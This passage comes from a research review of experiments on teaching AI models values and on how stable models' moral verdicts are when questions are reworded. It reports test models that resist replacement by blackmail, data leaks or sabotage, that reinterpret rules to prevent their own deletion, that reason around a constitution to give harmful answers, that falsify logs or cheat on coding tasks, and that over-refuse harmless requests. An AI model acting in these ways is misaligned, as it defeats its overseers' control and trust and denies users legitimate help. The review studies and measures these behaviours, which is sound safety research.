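The models drew the sensible conclusion almost perfectly, but they often drew the arbitrary ones too. Huang and colleagues conclude that both come from the same tendency to link things that occur together. Some of the arbitrary scores support this less than they seem to, because a model could score near 2 just by recognising the type of answer. Qwen2's scores with wrong languages and programming languages show no sign of the link. The sport and music column is stronger evidence, because every model scored well below 2 on a connection that exists only in the training data. Training on both facts for four people per city could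 be enough to create such a link.

A one-layer model shows why the training method would not distinguish the two cases. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data includes the fact that Alice speaks French but not what Raul speaks. The weights from Alice to "Paris", from Alice to "French" and from Raul to "Paris" are 1, and the missing weight from Raul to "French" is g. Ma and colleagues' model of the reversal curse also had three weights of 1 and an unknown g, and its nuclear norm was smallest when g was 1. Training therefore creates a link from Raul to "French" that is as strong as Alice's. The calculation is the same if "Java" replaces "French".

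The rewording tests by Meinke and Evans do not rule out this kind of learning. They are evidence that the model is not simply matching words, but a model can associate the concept of a country with the concept of women teachers however the statement is worded.

For the shop's rule, association and logic lead to the same response in many of the cases a tester would naturally try. If training has linked requests for customers' addresses with refusal, the model will decline to give out Ada Rossi's street, probably under any wording that brings up addresses and refusal. The responses differ when an adult customer has agreed that the courier may have her address, because the association still pushes the model toward refusal even though the rule gives no reason to refuse.

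A question about the contrapositive can also distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that has only learned to connect sharing addresses with customers who have not agreed. Suppose a tester says that a clerk was permitted to share a customer's address and that the rule has no exceptions, then asks whether the customer had agreed. The rule implies that she had, but the second model might well answer that she hadn't.

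## Does training a model to state or explain a value change what it does?

The shop's supplier could also train the model to voice an opinion, instead of giving it descriptions of itself to read. In the training conversations, the model would tell people that it is wrong to give out a customer's address without her agreement, and explain why, but none of them would ask it for an address. If a caller later asked for Ada Rossi's street, the model would have to act on that opinion by refusing, which it had never practised.

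Experiments show that training a model to state or explain a value can change what it does. The size of the effect depends on the other examples the model was trained on and on any later training.

### From opinion to refusal

The most direct test is a blogger's informal experiment with small models. The blogger chose Catholic morals as the test case rather than murder or bomb-making, because the internet is full of conversations in which chatbots refuse to help with those, and a model can learn the refusals in pretraining. The blogger also started from a base model, which has had pretraining but no training as an assistant.

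The model was a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Of its 6,000 training conversations, 45 percent were ordinary questions and answers. In another 45 percent, the assistant spoke as a Catholic, for example on whether abortion is always wrong. The remaining 10 percent were refusals with no moral content, such as declining a question because it was unclear or needed live information. Across the training conversations, the assistant called many acts wrong but never refused anything on moral grounds.

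After this training, the model refused 80 percent of about 40 requests that a Catholic would probably object to, and only 8 percent of 40 unrelated requests. When the blogger left the non-moral refusals out of the training data, the model refused about 17 percent of the offending requests and deflected or half-answered another 17 percent. So the opinions rarely led to refusals unless the model had also seen an assistant refuse something. The blogger argues that an assistant that answers every question, even a confused one, is an unusually compliant character, and that a model that learns to play that character is unlikely to object to anything.

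Pretraining could still account for the Catholic model's refusals, since internet text includes many examples of Catholics refusing to do things. To rule this out, the blogger invented a religion called Gramenism, which reveres grasses and condemns monoculture, so its followers may not eat bread made from a single grain. A model trained on about 12,000 conversations in the same proportions refused about 60 percent of the requests that Gramenism forbids. In one failure, it gave a recipe for single-grain bread and seemed to treat such bread as something the religion loved. It had connected the bread with the religion but not with the prohibition, which is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that learns by association.

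The blogger calls these results preliminary. The tests were small, and another language model judged the answers, although its verdicts matched the blogger's own impression. With 40 questions, the 80 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the drop to 17 percent is much too large to be chance. The experiment doesn't show that commercial models refuse requests because of the opinions they state, and the blogger suspects that many of their refusals are rote.

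Condemning an act can backfire if the training text also demonstrates it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the same code without warnings. The effect was weaker when the training text described the code or referred to it indirectly instead of showing it. The Catholic model's training was closer to these weaker cases, because it discussed wrong acts without demonstrating them. By the same logic, a transcript in which a clerk reads out an address might teach a model to read out addresses, even if a note afterward says the clerk did wrong.

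### What examples leave open

Developers more often train models on examples of good behaviour than on opinions about it, but those examples usually fit several values at once. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant booking the next appointment could look for a doctor who explains things or simply for another family doctor.

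Each prompt in the benchmark listed 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For instance, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The test question then swapped the features, offering an agent that avoids harm but never adapts and one that corrects errors and adapts. The score was the percentage of questions on which the model predicted that the user would choose the option with the value they had preferred before.

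Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta went by the deeper value 30 percent of the time on average, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and more examples made no difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average to 33 percent, while having them reason before answering lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning.

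Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the models examples in context and did not train them, so the result is about how models interpret a handful of choices. Fine-tuning on the same choices might teach something else. A low score is also not clearly a mistake, because the choices fit both explanations equally well and some users do care most about whether an agent adapts. The models did well when given the values that the options embodied, so most of the difficulty was in inferring an unstated value.

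Fine-tuning on examples that don't state a value can also have unexpected effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed, but mostly in the same way and with no clear liberal or conservative lean. The copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided.

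### Giving the reason first

A developer can clarify which value the training examples are meant to teach by stating that value separately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on machine-written documents about its spec, such as memos, research reports and blog posts.

In their first demonstration, the researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to an attachment to American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American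 positions on economic and cultural questions.

Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the research, adds that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and that including both in the same documents was not enough. This suggests that the models learned something more specific than an association between certain cheeses and certain values.

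Li and colleagues then studied a safety problem called agentic misalignment. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, learns from the emails that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec explaining, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They midtrained two models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it, none of which involved an agent handling emails. The rate of harmful acts fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B.

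They compared this with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. The developer puts the spec in the prompt, asks a model to reason about it before answering, and keeps only the responses that follow it. The developer then removes the spec from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learns to write out the relevant rule from memory before applying it. In principle this should help with unfamiliar wordings, because the rule is in context when the model answers.

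Deliberative alignment alone left harmful acts at 48 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent in Qwen3-32B. But Li and colleagues used only its fine-tuning stage, and OpenAI's full method continues with reinforcement learning. As the researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, midtraining's advantage shrank, and Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful acts with or without it. Midtraining may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed to get the same result, at least on tests as easy as this one.

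The researchers also used midtraining to compare three specs with the same five rules. One stated the rules without reasons, one explained the values behind them, and one broke them into many subrules and was as long as the explained version. Both longer specs reduced harmful acts more than the bare rules did. They differed more in how often the model reinterpreted a rule to excuse a harmful act, for example by arguing that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule told it to prevent. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this happened.

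| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with many subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

A model that excuses itself in this way remembers the rule and understands its wording, but gives the words a meaning that their writer plainly didn't intend. Knowing the purpose of the rule makes that harder, and might help a model handle equivalent wordings for the same reason. "Do not share a customer's address unless the customer has agreed" and its contrapositive look different, but both make sense to someone who knows that the shop wants customers to decide who can find them. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it gave a related argument for relying less on detailed instructions, saying that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

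### From advice to action

Anthropic has tried similar methods on its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the right behaviour, using about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means but didn't. The scenarios closely resembled those in the test, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Even so, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

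The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction encouraging the model to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The agent in these responses made the same choice as before but discussed its reasons. Training on the new responses reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

A third set of conversations achieved the same improvement with about 3 million tokens of text, a tenth as much as the original transcripts. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced, and the assistant gave a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. The assistant had no dilemma of its own and took no action. As with the Catholic model, Claude learned to say what somebody ought to do and then acted that way itself. The quality of the advice mattered, since misconduct stayed at 19 percent when the researchers skipped the last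 step, in which Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

Training on the advice also seemed to carry over further than training on test-like scenarios. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

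Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories related to blackmail. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. This is some evidence that they had learned more than how to recite the text, though the models that remembered more had usually trained on more documents.

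Another approach is to reward a model directly for doing what it says. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) first asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handled certain kinds of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. The model said it would not produce stereotypes or discrimination, but in a separate conversation it agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the model itself to judge whether each response followed the rule it had stated. The share of requests it complied with on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1 to 10 percent.

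It isn't clear how much the stated rule contributed. Pres and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a judge that rated each response without seeing any rule, and that copy did slightly better on a test of whether the model refused requests it should refuse under its rule. They also had to prevent the training from rewarding empty rules. Otherwise, the model tended to give "be safe" as its principle in every situation, which almost any behaviour satisfies.

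The reverse training changed the model's stated rules to fit its behaviour, which made the rules far more informative about that behaviour. When another model used the stated rules to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92 percent of them, up from 36 percent before the training. A developer can thus make a model's rules and behaviour match by changing either one, but only changing the behaviour makes the model keep a rule that the developer chose.

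### When later training wears the value away

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third did not go through this stage. All three then received OpenAI's usual kind of reasoning training, mainly on mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

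The documents had a small effect, in the expected direction, on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two of the tests, and the bad-AI copy did better on one of those two. When the models worked as agents, with chances to falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the averages for all three copies were statistically indistinguishable.

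In the conversation tests, the model behaved at least as well with either set of documents as with none. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of AI alignment more prominent, whatever they said about it. If so, the documents' subject affected the model, but whether they showed the behaviour as good or bad made little difference, much as the warnings had made no difference to the code model.

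One reason Anthropic's researchers had more success may be the content of their documents. OpenAI's documents described imaginary AIs in general, while Li and colleagues' documents described the spec of the model being trained and gave reasons for it. The use of fiction is unlikely to be the problem, since Kutasov and colleagues' stories helped. Quantity, which OpenAI raises as a possible explanation, is also unlikely to be the reason, because OpenAI's documents came to about 340 million tokens and Li and colleagues used only 41 million.

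The training that followed probably matters more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples of the desired behaviour after midtraining, and found that neither stage alone came close to the effect of both. OpenAI's models got no such examples. The Catholic model needed something similar, since it rarely refused until it was given examples of refusals.

Li and colleagues also did not put their midtrained models through reinforcement learning. For the email tests, one of the researchers explained in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, they started from models that had already been trained as assistants. That training usually comes after midtraining, where it could weaken the effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. The two companies'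 findings are compatible, because a value learned from documents can last when later training supports it and fade when later training is unrelated to it.

Experiments on compassion for animals support this explanation. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This comparison is biased towards the documents, which contained about 27 times as much training text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary, unrelated instruction examples.

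The kind of later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a similar compassionate model, which scored 60.2 percent on English questions. It scored 35.7 percent after fine-tuning on general helpful answers, but 65.2 percent after fine-tuning on coding, which was not a significant change. Reinforcement learning on coding, however, lowered the model's average across all languages from roughly 44 percent to 30.3 percent. OpenAI's models went through far more reinforcement learning on coding, so it is not surprising that little of the documents' effect remained.

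Google DeepMind researchers also had trouble with midtraining. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts on Gemini 3 Flash, some of which badly damaged the model's general abilities. The early midtrained models could list the desired traits when asked for important values but did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining eventually helped on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on example conversations helped on all of them.

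Training that rewards breaking the rules is a harder test than training that ignores them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution through documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests phrased in an unusual way. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60 percent of new requests of this kind, compared with 82 percent for a copy that had never learned the constitution. After 120 steps, the two models' rates were almost the same.

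Learning the constitution did change the model's reasoning. Before 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model that had learned the constitution argued that the rules did not apply, in one case because the item was "just a small weapon". The other copy argued this way before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the refusals, so a model can evidently have a rule available, cite it, and still reason its way around it.

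This study also casts doubt on how much reasons help. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave no reasons for their rules, that said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and that derived the rules from America's interests. When asked about their choices, the models gave the reasons they had been taught, but they broke the rules at similar rates whichever constitution they were trained on. Li and colleagues had found explanations clearly better than rules alone. But the later study used a stranger reason, since few people would avoid harm chiefly to preserve America's lead in AI, and it applied much stronger pressure. Explanations may help a model extend a rule to new situations without making the rule any harder to train away.

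### Has anyone tested equivalent wordings?

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would train a model on a value in one wording and then test it on negated, contraposed or reversed wordings. The experiments above all changed the situation, the subject or the later training rather than only the wording of the rule, though a few of their results come close to this test.

A translation can be an equivalent wording. Seawell and colleagues did the later fine-tuning of their compassionate models only in English, but also tested them in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and other languages. The model trained on coding scored 32 points higher than the one trained on helpfulness on the English questions and 26 points higher on the others, so the damage done in English carried over to other languages.

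The evidence that the value itself carried over is weaker. Before any fine-tuning, the compassionate model scored 60.2 percent in English and 38.6 percent in other languages. Some of that 22-point gap probably reflects a small model's poorer command of those languages, since both fine-tuned models scored lower on another moral test when they answered in Hindi. The researchers also compared averages for the two groups of questions rather than comparing each question with its translation. Separating the value from language skill would require testing the same questions, in every language, on a model that had never read the compassion documents.

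Kutasov and colleagues found a gap with an even smaller change of wording. After training on the constitution, their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", although the two questions ask for the same thing when the model is Claude. The gap remained after they added good examples to the fine-tuning, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character called Claude. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

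The cause here may be the same as in the reversal curse, where a model ties a fact to the words it was trained on. Documents that say "Claude values honesty" tie the value to the name "Claude", and to apply it to itself, the model must also connect "Claude" with "you". A shop that trains a model on "The assistant never gives out a customer's address" likewise relies on the model connecting "the assistant" with whatever the prompt calls it.

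Google DeepMind researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and every training example showed it doing so appropriately. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers concluded that if too much of the data has the form "if X, then Y", a model learns "always do Y", because the condition is always true in that data and the model can fit the data while ignoring it. They got better results after mixing in ordinary conversations.

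The shop's model could lose the condition in its rule in the same way if the supplier trained it only on conversations in which the customer had not agreed. It would then pass many tests of equivalent wording and fail only when a customer had agreed, as would a model that had merely linked addresses with refusal.

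## Do models reach the same moral verdict when the question is turned around?

Testing a moral verdict requires only a finished model and two questions, whereas testing whether a value survives rewording in training requires a model that the tester can train. For example, a tester can ask whether a clerk should read out a customer's address, ask in a separate conversation whether the clerk should not, and compare the answers. Researchers have run many such tests with moral dilemmas, some on recent commercial models.

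Models' answers often don't match when the question is turned around. Much of the mismatch comes from how they handle yes-or-no and agree-or-disagree questions rather than from a change in which act they favour.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model read one of four proposals about what he should do and had to agree or disagree. Each model judged every proposal in every dilemma 30 times, making about 27,000 decisions in total with some extra runs.

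The table shows the percentage of answers across all 14 dilemmas that appeared to endorse the act. It uses the robbery as an example. When a proposal said "should not", disagreeing with it counted as endorsing the act.

| Proposal | Answer counted as endorsing | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | Agree | 24 | 25 | 37 |
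| He should not rob the store | Disagree | 77 | 34 | 21 |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | Agree | 31 | 32 | 39 |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | Disagree | 100 | 57 | 44 |

The models also disagreed with one another more often when the proposal was negative. Two models gave matching verdicts 73 percent of the time on "should" proposals and 59 percent of the time on "should not" proposals.

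The small models, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly disagreed with both wordings. They disagreed with "should" 76 percent of the time and with "should not" 77 percent of the time. Because disagreeing with "should not" counts as recommending the act, their recommendations appeared to rise from 24 to 77 percent.

A model that skipped the word "not" would produce this pattern, because it would read both proposals as "He should rob the store" and reject both. A model that tends to answer "disagree" would also produce it. Two of the dilemmas favour the second explanation. The small models agreed that the repairman should rob the store 52 percent of the time, but they never agreed that he should not. If they had skipped the "not", they would have agreed with each proposal about half the time. In a military dilemma, they always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and always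 disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun describe this result as ignoring the negation, but by their own scoring, a consistent model would answer this way.

Disagreeing with both proposals is reasonable if the act is permissible but not required, but this rarely explains the models' answers. Two people read a sample of 198 responses, including the models' written reasons, and found only one that treated the act this way.

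Their reading also showed that the agree-or-disagree answers exaggerate the swing. Of 102 sampled responses that counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the act, and in 25 of those the model's reasons opposed it. Using the readers' labels, Elkins and Chun estimated support for the act across all the models at 34 percent under "should", 26 percent under "should not" and 42 percent under the longer "should not" proposal. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving reasons, so some may have picked the wrong word and then given reasons for the other answer. The sample is small, with only nine apparent endorsements under plain "should", but it suggests that the models' positions changed much less than their one-word answers did.

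Another problem with the 100 percent figure is that the longer proposals change more than polarity. They also mention the daughter, add a condition, and move "should not" from robbing the store to saving the child. Someone who thinks robbery is wrong would reject "He should rob the store" but might also reject "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", because agreeing would seem to mean that a father should abandon his child. So Elkins and Chun don't attribute this result to negation alone.

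Large commercial models were also inconsistent. The US models agreed 40 percent of the time that the repairman should rob the store, yet disagreed 98 percent of the time that he should not. Elkins and Chun could compare models with and without reasoning in only one family, xAI's Grok 4.1, where the reasoning version swung 57 percent less across the four proposals. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the swings, so they are not just sampling noise.

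The models judged what somebody else should do, in dilemmas that Elkins and Chun chose because they have no clear answer, so these results don't test whether a model obeys an instruction. The shop's rule tells the model itself what to do, and it gives a clear answer in Ada Rossi's case. A model that changes its verdict about the repairman might still refuse every caller who asks for Ada Rossi's street. Elkins and Chun present a link between unstable verdicts and disobedience as a hypothesis for others to test.

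### Answering "no" to both questions

Psychologists had already noticed that models lean towards one answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Its preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to 404 Media, the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

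The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning that they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a second study with 490 participants. In that study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when a change in the question made "no" favour the opposite act, whereas the human participants did not. The researchers suspect that these biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

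A bias toward inaction and a bias toward the word "no" can lead to different answers. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Someone who prefers inaction will answer "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", consistently choosing to stay. A model that prefers the word "no" will answer "no" to both questions, so it chooses to help only when asked the second one.

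A larger test of omission bias cannot tell them apart. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to act, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend put it down in the second.

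Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6 to 55 percent of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones in the same family. The rate for Llama 3.1, for instance, was 49 percent with 8 billion parameters and 11 percent with 70 billion. But the question always asked about stepping in, so "no" meant inaction, and a bias toward the word "no" would have produced the same result as a bias against acting. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both questions least often, but it answered "yes" to both in 23 percent of pairs.

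The two versions of the question are also not equivalent, because a person who believes the friend should decide could coherently answer "no" to both. Lee and colleagues also selected difficult scenarios, keeping those on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Across the eight models, the average rate of double "no" answers was about 30 percent on the selected scenarios and 12 percent on a sample of the rejected ones.

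Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by prompting, with mixed results. The bias fell on average when the model reasoned before answering or began by stating a relevant moral principle, but rose when the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. They suggest that a model that has already answered "no" tends to generate reasons to keep that answer. The prompts that helped also led models to answer "yes" to both questions more often, so part of the improvement came from replacing the original bias with one toward "yes".

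### Separating the opinion from the answer

Reversing a yes-or-no question changes three things at once: the verdict each answer expresses, the word that expresses it, and that word's place in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three factors in 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

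The basic comparison is between "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let p be the chance that the model sides with an act when the question is whether it approves, and q the chance that it does so when the question is whether it opposes. Then:

- the model's stance is p + q − 1, which is positive if it favours the act
- the pull of the answer format is p − q, which is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no"

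Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30 percent of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90 percent of the time. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, slightly in favour. The pull is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, strongly towards "no". Anyone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was against the act.

Huang then reversed the order of the two options. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Huang's figures imply a pull of about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the preference for the word "no". The remaining −0.21 is a preference for whichever option came last, which strengthens the pull toward "no" when "yes" comes first and weakens it when "no" comes first.

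Replacing "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varying which letter stood for which answer, exposed another bias in some newer models, which tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. They would say that they approved if asked whether they approved, and that they opposed if asked whether they opposed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had a pull of only −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions but +0.42 towards affirming. It would look consistent on an ordinary reversed-question test, perhaps because an aversion to the word "yes" cancelled its preference for affirming. Changing the labels can also shift models' answers, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

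Asking the models to reason changed these biases but did not reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 had several biases with reasoning off and only small ones at its highest reasoning setting. Luna was biased toward affirming at every reasoning setting Huang tried.

The models' opinions on the dilemmas were fairly steady, even when their yes-or-no answers contradicted each other. Huang had them rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 formats, instead of answering yes or no. On a scale from −1 to 1, the spread between formats was 0.10 to 0.21, compared with biases of up to 0.9 in the yes-or-no answers. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model recorded it, the results correlated closely with the ratings (typically 0.87).

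Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asserts. Five models classified passages from legal texts by answering questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether that answer means agreeing or disagreeing, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

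Braun's own counts don't show a bias towards "no". A consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers would be "no". GPT-4o answered "no" 51 percent of the time, but the other four models did so only 35 to 40 percent of the time, so they leaned towards "yes". Braun found a bias towards "no" by comparing these answers with those to a neutral question that offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Most of the models chose the first option far more often in that version, so the comparison mixes the effect of "yes" and "no" with an effect of the named options. GPT-4o's balance is consistent with the study by Cheung and colleagues, where it was also the exception. For the other models, the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

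### The same story told differently

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually tell a story rather than put forward a proposal. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged who was at fault in the original stories and in edited versions, with 129,156 judgments of the edited versions. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

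| Change | Verdicts that changed (percent) |
|---|---|
| None, the same story again | 4 to 13, depending on the model |
| A small edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5 |
| An added line meant to persuade | 10.8 |
| Retold in the first person without the forum's jargon | 21.3 |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3 |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to a separate set-up message | 22.5 |
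| No instructions, only the story | 55.0 |

Small edits changed no more verdicts than repeating the same question did. Retelling the story changed about three times as many. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the models treating the narrator's viewpoint as a clue about the situation.

Viewpoint probably explains only part of the effect of retelling. The original stories were already in the first person, so the first-person retelling mainly dropped the forum's customs, such as its usual closing question. It still changed 21 percent of verdicts, and the third-person retelling changed only 6 percentage points more. The researchers also adapted the judging instructions to each format, which may account for some of the effect. Just moving the instructions to another message changed 22.5 percent of verdicts.

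Verdicts changed mostly in doubtful cases. Editing the story changed a model's verdict 9 percent of the time when it had originally blamed the other person, and 54 percent of the time when it had blamed nobody. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new line adds information about the man's attitude rather than restating the story, and a human adviser might well think less of him for it.

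The result without instructions is the least comparable with the others because models tended to offer sympathy and practical suggestions, and another model had to infer what verdict, if any, the advice implied.

Reasoning helped less when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions than it had with Grok. Four reasoning models changed 19 percent of their verdicts. Models checked their own conclusions most often on stories with the least stable verdicts, probably because these were the hardest to judge.

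Changing a pronoun can change a model's verdict. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) asked nine models whether sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair, and rewrote each sentence with other pronouns and with labels such as "as a woman". The models called sentences about "you" fair less often than sentences about other people. They also favoured people described as non-binary and disfavoured men. Changing the subject's gender does change a fact about the case, but that fact should not affect whether hard work deserves a raise.

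Training can make verdicts steadier in one respect and less steady in another. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), had a small Gemma 4 model write eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model then compared its arguments in pairs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the winners. As training went on, its arguments contained fewer qualifications and more statements about what someone must do.

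Reversing the order of the options changed 6.6 percent of the trained model's verdicts on difficult dilemmas, down from 14.3 percent. But the model accepted a user's description of a problem without questioning it in 7.5 percent of advice requests, up from 5.2 percent. This rate also rose when a larger model judged the same answers. The trained model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

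Giving the original model four chosen examples in its prompt, with no training, had a similar but stronger effect. Changing the order then altered only 2.1 percent of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of requests. A developer who tested only for order would have judged both versions a clear improvement. A model trained to be firm about the shop's rule could likewise give the same answer when a tester reorders the options but still accept a caller's assurance that sending flowers doesn't count as sharing an address.

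### What the word "must" adds

Rules for models often use words such as "must" and "should", and models appear to react strongly to these words. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words of obligation to everyday sentences that describe no duty, producing sentences such as "You should have an umbrella when it rains", which is sensible advice but not a duty. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's ratings of how clearly such sentences expressed an obligation rose from 1.9 to 3.3 when the word was added, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

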